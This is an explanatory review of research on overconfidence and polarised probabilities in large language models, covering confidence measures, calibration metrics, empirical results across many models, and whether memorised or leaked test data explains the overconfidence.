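# Overconfidence and polarised probabilities in large language models: intrinsic to the model or caused by memorised data?

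## What does it mean for a model to be overconfident or to give polarised probabilities?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of it. People can check these probabilities as they would check a weather forecast, by seeing whether it rained on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Language models often fail this check because their probabilities are close to 0 or 1 even on questions they get wrong, which researchers call overconfidence. One explanation is that overconfidence comes from the model itself and the way its developers trained it. Another is that the training text contained the test questions or their answers, so the near-certainty reflects memory. Telling these explanations apart requires specifying what "the model's confidence" refers to, because it can mean at least three different numbers.

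### Three numbers that go by the name of confidence

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each new token, the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is the resulting token probability, and the sum runs over all the tokens being compared. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two candidates, A and B, A has a probability of 70% if its logit is 0.85 higher than B's, and 99.3% if it is 5 higher. If it is 14 higher, B's probability is below one in a million.

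Models always give some probability to tokens that don't answer the question, such as a line break. For a multiple-choice question, researchers therefore keep only the probabilities of the option labels and rescale them to sum to 1. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked models whether a respondent to a US census survey earned more than $50,000, and took P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) as the score. Models tend to favour one position in a list of options, so the researchers also ran each question with the options swapped and averaged the results. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) rescales over four options by applying the softmax only to the logits of A, B, C and D. Rescaling discards the probability given to other tokens, so a model that gives A 2% and B 0.1% comes out at 95% for A.

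A simpler way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. The prompt in *ConfTuner* (2025), a training method, asks for an answer followed by a line such as "Confidence: 80%", which gives the model's stated confidence. The model generates this number like any other text and tends to favour multiples of five. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), these received 92.4% of the probability on the most likely tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. But stated confidence reflects more than a preference for round numbers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), activity inside Google's Gemma model just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, in addition to what the token probabilities explained.

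Sampled frequency is how often a model gives a particular answer when asked the same question many times. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, illustrate the need for it with a question about the capital of France. A model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a whole sentence, and these wordings divide the token probability between them. Grouping the replies by meaning counts them as the same answer, so if seven out of ten replies mean Paris, its sampled frequency is 0.7. The method requires several runs per question, and ten runs can give only eleven different values.

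The three numbers need not agree. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. It answered A in all 200 runs, a sampled frequency of 1.00. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30.

A token probability describes text, but readers usually want to know about the world. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models on the records of 660 hospital patients, asking whether each patient had a given diagnosis. Physicians had found sepsis in 43% of the patients and heart failure in 11%. The probabilities from the answer tokens were all between 0.323 and 0.337, and they ranked the patients no better than chance.

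The token probability of a fixed answer depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) varied that text while keeping the answers of five open models on four question sets unchanged. When the answers followed only the question, their mean token probability was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set. When they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, the mean was 0.732, and it exceeded accuracy in all 20. The same answers can therefore make a model look underconfident or overconfident, depending on the text that precedes them when their probability is measured.

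Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This raises the token probability of the answer whether or not the reasoning is sound, because once the reasoning has concluded B, B is the obvious next token. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme case in models that take images as well as text. After one round of reasoning and answering, these models assigned almost all the probability to their answers in later rounds. The frequency of an answer across sampled runs is less affected, because the model starts its reasoning afresh in each run.

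Stated confidence has a different weakness because models do not always act on it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on trivia and mathematics questions, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. Answering is better than passing on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should always answer. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

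Researchers disagree about which number is best calibrated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters as finding that stated confidence is less reliable than token probability and more prone to overconfidence. Cruz and colleagues found the reverse on their census questions for most of the chat models they tested. Kim and Kang's results suggest that some of this disagreement comes from how confidence is measured, and a claim that a model is overconfident is incomplete without specifying which number is meant.

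### Calibration and the scores that measure it

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. Cruz and colleagues write it as a condition on every value r that a model's score f(x) takes:

P(Y = 1 | f(x) = r) = r

A model is calibrated if, among the cases it scores 0.8, the event happens in 80%, and likewise for every other score. The event can be something in the world, such as a person earning above $50,000, or it can be the model's chosen answer being right. A score of 0.03 for "above $50,000" amounts to 97% confidence in "below", so probabilities near 0 express near-certainty just as those near 1 do. Calibration is a property of a whole set of questions, and it is a weak one, because a forecaster who gives every case the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated.

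The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy on a set of questions Q:

gap = conf(Q) − acc(Q)

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrowed this measure from psychology. Across eleven models, mean stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a gap of +9 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average, so a model whose confidence is 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half has a gap of zero.

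Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents most of that cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten, and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is bin m, nₘ is the number of answers in it, and N is the total number of answers. ECE has no sign, so the gap is still needed to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

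The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − yₙ)²

It is 0 at best and 1 at worst. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the standard split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, which Murphy published in 1973:

BS = REL − RES + UNC

REL = E[(p − π(p))²]

RES = E[(π(p) − π̄)²]

UNC = π̄(1 − π̄)

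In a test of a model's answers, π(p) is the share of answers given probability p that are right, and π̄ is the share of all answers that are right. Reliability is the squared distance from calibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the probabilities separate answers that are usually right from those that are usually wrong. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who gives π̄ every time.

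Log loss penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score, whose penalty for a single answer never exceeds 1. In the form that appears in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), a model that assigns probability p to a statement receives a penalty of −ln p if the statement is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. For a false statement, the penalty is 4.6 at p = 0.99, 6.9 at p = 0.999 and infinite at p = 1.

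AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, looks only at the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Squeezing all the probabilities into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 without changing their order would leave the AUC unchanged but could make calibration much worse.

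If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and assigns a probability of 0.99 to every answer, its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99² = 0.196, and its log loss is 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 4.605 = 0.93. The 20 wrong answers account for nearly all of both scores. The table compares this with two other ways of distributing confidence over the same answers.

| Measure | 0.99 on every answer | 0.80 on every answer | 0.95 on 80 answers (76 right), 0.20 on 20 (4 right) |
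|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | +0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.070 |
| Reliability | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Log loss | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.875 |

Lowering 0.99 to 0.80 removes all the calibration error and nearly halves the log loss, but a user still can't tell which 20 answers are wrong. Only the last column helps identify them. Ghosh and colleagues found a real case close to the middle column. On 842 questions, after they recalibrated each signal, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampled frequency (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the overall share of right answers. But sampled frequency had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

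### Polarised is not the same as overconfident

A polarised distribution has most of its probabilities near 0 and 1 and few in between. A perfect forecaster would produce one on questions with fixed, known answers. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, derives this from the Brier score, which can reach zero only if the forecasts vary exactly as much as the outcomes, and the outcomes are all 0s and 1s. A model that gives 0.99 to its answers about a hundred capital cities and gets 99 right is polarised and perfectly calibrated. A model can also be overconfident without being polarised. If it gives 0.70 to every answer and gets half of them right, it is overconfident by 20 points.

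Extreme probabilities are a mistake when the facts in the question do not settle the answer. The doubt that remains however much the model has learned is called outcome uncertainty. If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast for heads on the next toss is 0.70, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecast of 1.00 has a worse expected score of 0.30.

The income task of Cruz and colleagues is similar, because two people who share all ten listed attributes may earn different amounts. They fitted a conventional statistical model to 1.5 million respondents, and it was almost perfectly calibrated but still wrong about 18% of people. Chat models often gave scores near 0 or 1 despite this uncertainty. Tests with fixed answers can hide this fault, because a more accurate model should also be more certain on those tests.

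Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, also separate polarisation from overconfidence, but they use "polarisation" for a more drastic collapse, in which scores no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Later corrections such as temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, cannot restore the distinction. ECE can miss this collapse because a model that gives 0.95 to every answer and is right 95% of the time looks calibrated. Scores can also bunch near 0 and 1 without losing this much information. For example, the chat version of Llama 3 70B had an ECE of 0.27 on the income task of Cruz and colleagues but still ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.86.

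### Training stages and memory

A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. The penalty in that training is log loss, which gives some reason to expect good calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a base model gave 70% to answers that were right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the penalty, and training should make improvements that easy. The chat models above are instruction-tuned, which means they are base models trained further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or graders prefer. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports overconfidence in several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that had this further training.

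A model memorises particular training text or answers by storing them in its weights, so that it can reproduce them or favours them. It may memorise only part of a dataset. In *AutoElicit* (2024), a language model could continue the first few rows of some public datasets with some success, but not rows picked at random. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports overconfidence in models that memorised their examples during additional training on reasoning problems.

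Leakage, which many papers call contamination, is the presence of test questions, their answers or close copies in the training data. It makes memorisation possible but does not guarantee it, because a model may retain nothing from a text that appeared only once in training. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the outcome of a later event.

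Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of its answers on a public test and gets 80% of them right. If the test leaked into the training data, memorised data may have caused the overconfidence. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is just as wide on questions whose answers the model cannot have memorised, the overconfidence is intrinsic, meaning it comes from the model or its training. The question is how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

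## How often are models nearly certain and wrong?

Michael and colleagues measured an overall gap of 9 points, which combines much larger gaps in both directions. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of analyses, and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. For each question, the model reasoned briefly, chose an answer and stated how likely that answer was to be right. The questions came from four public sets: logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT), true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), science trivia (SciQ) and reading comprehension from the SAT, a college admission test. The table gives mean confidence followed by accuracy, in per cent.

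| Model | LSAT logic | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 / 34 | 86 / 69 | 95 / 91 | 86 / 84 |
| GPT-4o | 86 / 36 | 93 / 85 | 92 / 97 | 79 / 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71 / 45 | 92 / 84 | 92 / 97 | 83 / 99 |
| OpenAI o3 | 82 / 97 | 83 / 86 | 83 / 98 | 76 / 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 / 97 | 99 / 85 | 95 / 98 | 93 / 99 |
| Average of all eleven | 84 / 59 | 92 / 82 | 91 / 96 | 82 / 94 |

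GPT-4o was 86% confident on the LSAT puzzles but solved only 36% of them, while random guessing among the five options would have solved 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks almost perfectly calibrated on the same puzzles, with 98% confidence and 97% accuracy. But it was 99% confident on the BoolQ trivia and got 85% right, so its good calibration on the LSAT probably comes more from skill at logic puzzles than from an ability to tell when it might fail. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on all four question sets, so overconfidence is not universal even among models of the same period. The LSAT figures cover just 86 questions because the researchers kept only those that every model answered in a usable form.

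In a fifth set, HaluEval, the models read a passage, a question and a ready-made answer, and stated the probability that the answer was right. About half the answers were deliberately false, and 52% were right. o3 gave the answers an average probability of 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 96%. Even if Sonnet 4 had given every right answer 100%, its average for the false ones would have been at least 91%.

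### The hard-easy effect

The models were most overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues also found it with LifeEval, their own test, which varies the difficulty of the questions but not their type.

The effect arises whenever confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, even if the model has no general bias towards certainty. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard and half are easy. A model gets 60% of the hard ones and all of the easy ones right, but it recognises each kind only 75% of the time. Its accuracy will be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 100% = 70% on the questions it classes as hard, and 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 60% = 90% on those it classes as easy. If it is perfectly calibrated, it will state 70% confidence on the first group and 90%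 on the second.

If we sort the same questions by their true difficulty, the model's mean confidence on the hard ones is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 90% = 75%, 15 points above its accuracy. On the easy ones it is 85%, 15 points below its accuracy. A test with only the hard questions would make this perfectly calibrated model look clearly overconfident.

Michael and colleagues accept that their average gap partly reflects a choice of difficult questions. They think this doesn't explain the whole gap, because a model can lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing. Some of their figures are also hard to explain by noise alone. The mean confidence of Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 86% and 95% on the four sets in the table, while its accuracy ranged from 34% to 91%. With each set weighted equally, its mean confidence was 89% and its accuracy was 69%.

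The hard-easy effect complicates attempts to detect memorisation by comparing old questions with new ones. If the new questions are harder, the overconfidence gap will widen whether or not the model has memorised the old ones. Michael and colleagues think the answers to sets such as SciQ were probably in the training data, yet most of the models were underconfident on SciQ. This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because SciQ is also easy.

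### Reasoning problems that a program generated

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on algorithmically generated reasoning problems with known yes-or-no answers. The models were unlikely to have seen these problems in training, although they may have memorised facts that the problems used. All five were overconfident, from about 20 points for OpenAI's o1 to about 60 for GPT-3.5. Their confidence was very similar, so the gap between confidence and accuracy varied mostly because their accuracy differed widely.

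Even when the three most accurate models (o1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) stated 100% confidence, they were wrong 14% to 20% of the time. The models were less accurate when they stated lower confidence, but their confidence fell far less than their accuracy. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by around 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence. At a stated 90%, these two models would therefore be right only about 55% to 61% of the time.

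The researchers also gave a subset of the problems to people recruited online, who were right 66% of the time and 70% confident on average. They were about as accurate as GPT-4o and far less overconfident. People who said they were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, much like the better models. The models rarely reported confidence as low as 50%, but people did so for nearly 35% of their answers, and 54% of those were right.

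This affects people who rely on the models. When Sun and colleagues showed participants a model's answer and let them revise their own, the participants' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points. Showing the model's confidence as well brought no significant further gain, and it raised participants' overconfidence by 7.6 points from a starting level of about 4.

### What the distributions look like

On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' stated probabilities were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Four of the six chat models stated only multiples of 5%. In the three models for which Michael and colleagues could obtain token probabilities, fewer than 1% of those probabilities were multiples of 5%.

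A study of medical questions shows how the two kinds of confidence differ between right and wrong answers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from MedQA, a public collection of US medical licensing exam questions. Each model replied with a letter and then a confidence from 0 to 100, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also recorded the token probability of the letter. Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o.

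Nearly all the confidence scores the models stated were multiples of five above 80, whether the answer was right or wrong. The typical score was 90 for Llama 3.1 70B and 100 for GPT-3.5. Token probabilities also clustered near 1, but they were more spread out for wrong answers. When a model was wrong, it frequently divided the probability among several answer letters instead of giving nearly all of it to one, as it often did when it was right.

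For each model and each kind of confidence, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers at or above that cut-off. In practice, a cut-off of 98 for stated confidence means a stated 100, and a token cut-off of 100 is rounded.

| Model | Stated cut-off | Right answers above | Wrong answers above | Token cut-off | Right answers above | Wrong answers above |
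|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 95% | 91% | 98 | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 70% | 51% | 100 | 71% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 66% | 26% | 100 | 79% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85 | 90% | 72% | 99 | 66% | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 98 | 55% | 52% | 92 | 44% | 12% |

GPT-3.5 got about 40% of the questions wrong and stated a confidence of 100, the maximum, for 91% of those errors. More than a third of all its answers were therefore wrong and given with maximum confidence. GPT-4o made far fewer errors, and 13% of them had a token probability of almost 1. These errors were between 1% and 2% of all its answers.

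Token probability ranked the answers better than stated confidence in every model, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 (close to guessing) to 0.70. For GPT-4o, though, the Brier scores, which measure average squared error, were nearly the same, at 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. One measure can rank answers much better than another with almost the same average squared error, particularly when the model makes few mistakes.

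Michael and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-4o and two Llama models, where token probabilities were usually slightly worse calibrated than stated confidence. They were also higher. A likely reason is that these models wrote out their reasoning first, which raises the token probability of the answer. Bentegeac and colleagues avoided this by asking for the answer letter straight away.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plotted the stated confidence of the best and worst calibrated of 15 models on four-option questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, stated confidences ranging from low to high, and was right more often when it was more confident. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, almost always stated a confidence either near 25%, the success rate of random guessing, or between 80% and 100%.

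### Predicting success before and during a task

Overconfidence also affects decisions about what to attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict, before trying, whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

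A second experiment tested whether the models could learn from failure. Each model received nine contract offers in a row, earning a dollar for a correct program and losing a dollar for an incorrect one. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and told it the result after each contract it accepted. At the ninth offer, every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%. But several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 increased their profits, mainly by declining more contracts. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a similar failure to adjust in chatbots that had just done badly on a test.

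In this experiment, the models' decisions mostly followed their stated probabilities. Each model accepted contracts when its stated probability was above a fairly steady threshold. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, by contrast, often passed on questions despite stating 90% or more. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in the same short reply, which makes it easy for a model to keep them consistent.

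The third experiment used 499 software repair tasks in which a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps. After every step, ten models estimated their chance of success. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on the tasks they would solve, but also gained it slowly on those they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others. More reasoning can even worsen calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence before and after solving a problem, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially less calibrated afterwards on logic questions.

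*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment on the same question in research mathematics. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed those that were already solved or badly posed, which left 87. The model's mean forecast was 62%, but it settled nine of the 87, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

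The forecasts were still informative, with an AUC of 0.71, and the model settled three of the eight problems it had rated between 80% and 89%. The forecasts were not polarised, since 42 of the 87 lay between 50% and 59%. Memorised answers cannot explain the gap, because these conjectures had no known solutions when the model made its forecasts. But the design exaggerates overconfidence. A model that selects the problems with the highest estimates will include many whose estimates are too high by chance, and the study has no forecasts below 50% to offset them.

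### Newer models

Overconfidence persists in models from the second half of 2026, although its size varies greatly between models and tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six companies' leading models 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, with three runs per question. The documents were new, so the models could hardly have memorised the answers. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for every answer, with an average of 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated. When it stated 90 or more, its confidence averaged 94.5 and 95% of its answers were right.

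With irrelevant documents added, the six models together gave a confidence of 80 or more for 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72%. That share is uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as dates in a different format. A provisional regrading lowered it to about 50%. High-confidence errors remained common under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

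The hard-easy effect appears in these results too. On a simple chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.9% confidence and got 97% right, so it looked well calibrated. Its confidence was almost the same as on the document questions, and only its accuracy differed. Fable 5 was underconfident on the quiz, with 89% confidence and 97% accuracy.

Two GPT-6 models show the same dependence on the task. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models judged whether texts contained hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content. GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence gap was 16 points and GPT-6 Luna's was 18. On one of the five types of hallucination, Luna had a gap of 31 points and was right less than 50% of the time at every confidence level between 55% and 95%. Across the whole study, calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model.

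Newer models may have become better at ranking their answers by stated confidence. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents on analysing four decades of satellite images and had them state their confidence in each answer. For the six most accurate agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, stated confidence had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.85, compared with a high of 0.70 in the medical study, for GPT-4o. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and the improvement does not extend to every task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of guessing authors' ages, stated confidence was almost unrelated to correctness for GPT-5.6 Sol and only weakly positively correlated with it for Fable 5 (0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88% confidence and was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

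Models can also be accurate when they state low confidence. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name the author of a single piece of writing. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. This may be a sign of underconfidence, although the figure combines all its answers from 25% upwards. Success on this task depends heavily on what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author of 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by writers it said it did not know at all.

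## How could memorised data cause overconfidence, and what would show it?

Memorising a test question usually makes a model more confident in its answer, but also makes that answer more likely to be right. If memorised data cause overconfidence, they must therefore produce confident errors on other questions, whether similar to the memorised ones or unrelated.

### Why leaked items tend to hide overconfidence

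Suppose 40% of the items in a public test leaked into a model's training data and the other 60% did not.

| Items | Share of test | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 40% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Clean | 60% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All | 100% | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The overall gap is the average of the gaps in the two groups, weighted by their size. If λ is the leaked share, L the leaked items and C the clean ones, then:

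gap(Q) = λ · gap(L) + (1 − λ) · gap(C)

In the example, the overall gap is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. Removing the leaked items would increase it to 0.30, although a researcher who blamed leakage for the overconfidence might expect it to shrink. If 80% of the items had leaked, the overall gap would be only 0.07, and a model that is badly overconfident on new questions would look almost calibrated.

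Leakage moves 40% of the probabilities to 0.99, which makes the distribution more polarised. Memorised data can therefore explain extreme probabilities without explaining overconfidence.

The accuracy of 0.98 holds only if the model memorised the leaked answers thoroughly. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven public tests into the training text of their own models. The largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), correctly answered 52% of unseen questions, 68% of those it had seen four times, 82% of those it had seen twelve times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. So a model that has seen leaked questions only a few times may still get many of them wrong, and it will be overconfident on them if its confidence has risen faster than its accuracy.

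At least one recent model has memorised most of a public test set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models from Chinese developers keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of the test problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, word for word with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for fewer than 1%. The ERNIE model's scores imply that, in an ordinary test run, it solved about 92% of the problems it could recite and 86% of the others, so it still got some of the recited problems wrong.

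Models could have memorised values from actuarial tables that would help them on LifeEval, so Michael and colleagues separately analysed the 4,188 responses that showed no evidence of this. The models were still overconfident on these responses, and the hard-easy effect was as strong as in the full set.

### Four routes from memory to a confident error

In misplaced recall, a question resembles a memorised one but has a different answer, and the model gives the memorised answer. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, collected 25 well-known logic puzzles and wrote 149 altered versions with different solutions. The best models solved nearly all the originals but far fewer of the altered puzzles, often because they repeated the original solution. The researchers describe these errors as confident, but they measured accuracy, not confidence.

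Coding agents can make the same mistake. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit in which Kimi K3.1, in 23% of its attempts, stated rules that exist only in a test's hidden grading code. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the agent kept applying the original rule.

Memorising a problem may not help a model solve a close variant. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. At around 100 copies, scores on the original problems jumped to their maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero. If a model's confidence does not fall with its accuracy on such variants, the model will be extremely overconfident. These models had at most 344 million parameters, though,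 and larger ones can solve many variants by reasoning.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tried to trace individual errors to patterns in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with a searchable training corpus. For each token in a reasoning step, they took the 20 most probable candidates and checked whether the more probable candidates were also more common in the training text. They did this for three contexts: the words just before the token, the most influential words in the question, and the most influential words in the answer so far. In one example, the model miscounted the fruits in a list and wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and the model's probabilities closely followed how common each candidate was after "appearing".

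On school mathematics problems, the immediately preceding words gave the highest correlation for 67% of the wrong tokens. One of the three contexts always comes out highest, even if all the correlations are weak, so this figure is not the share of errors caused by memory. A more useful result is that the token with the highest correlation in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random. Correlations were also higher in correct steps on ordinary problems but higher in incorrect steps on problems with rarer numbers or formats, a reversal that misplaced recall would produce. However, the method tests whether probabilities follow frequencies in the training text, not whether they are too high.

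Repeated falsehoods are a different problem, because the training data themselves are wrong or out of date. If a company has changed its chief executive, most pages about it may still name the old one. A model that gives the old name a probability of 95% may be predicting text accurately while being wrong about the world. The closest evidence comes from controlled experiments in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), where misleading associations in training data led to false answers, often with high confidence. Larger models gave such answers too, and training models to decline questions did not solve the problem.

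A model may also have seen a question without its answer, for instance in a list of exam questions with no solutions. If the familiar wording raises its confidence, the model will be overconfident. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) tested how leaking all or part of a translation test into the training data affects scores. Leaking both the original sentences and their translations raised the scores of a model with 8 billion parameters by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. The effect was 2.5 times as large as in a model with 1 billion parameters. Leaking only the originals or only the translations generally had a smaller and less consistent effect. Seeing a question alone therefore seems to add little accuracy, but the experiment did not test whether it adds confidence.

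In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue that familiarity inflates confidence. They asked four models to write scientific, technical and medical tasks that the models were confident they could do. They then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions into another language and changed the numbers by about 15%. The models could either solve the altered tasks or reject them as infeasible. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 79%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46%.

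Kale and Nadadur conclude that memorised solutions gave the models false confidence in the original tasks. The inference is weak because they did not check whether the tasks were in the training data, and their changes may have made some tasks incoherent. Rejecting unfamiliar tasks is also a form of caution. If models generally do this, they should be less overconfident on new questions than on familiar ones.

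The last route is carried-over certainty, in which a model that becomes very certain about memorised items may be equally certain about questions it has never seen. Log loss keeps falling as the probability of the memorised text approaches 1, so even after the model has memorised an item, each extra pass raises that probability and lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including valid ones.

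*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* compared Llama 3.1 8B after three and after ten training passes through the same mathematics problems. Accuracy on test problems outside that set was almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%. But the expected calibration error rose from 0.145 to 0.204, and most of the ten-pass model's confidence scores were above 0.9. Confidence was measured as the average token probability over the whole written solution, so part of the increase may come from certainty about wording.

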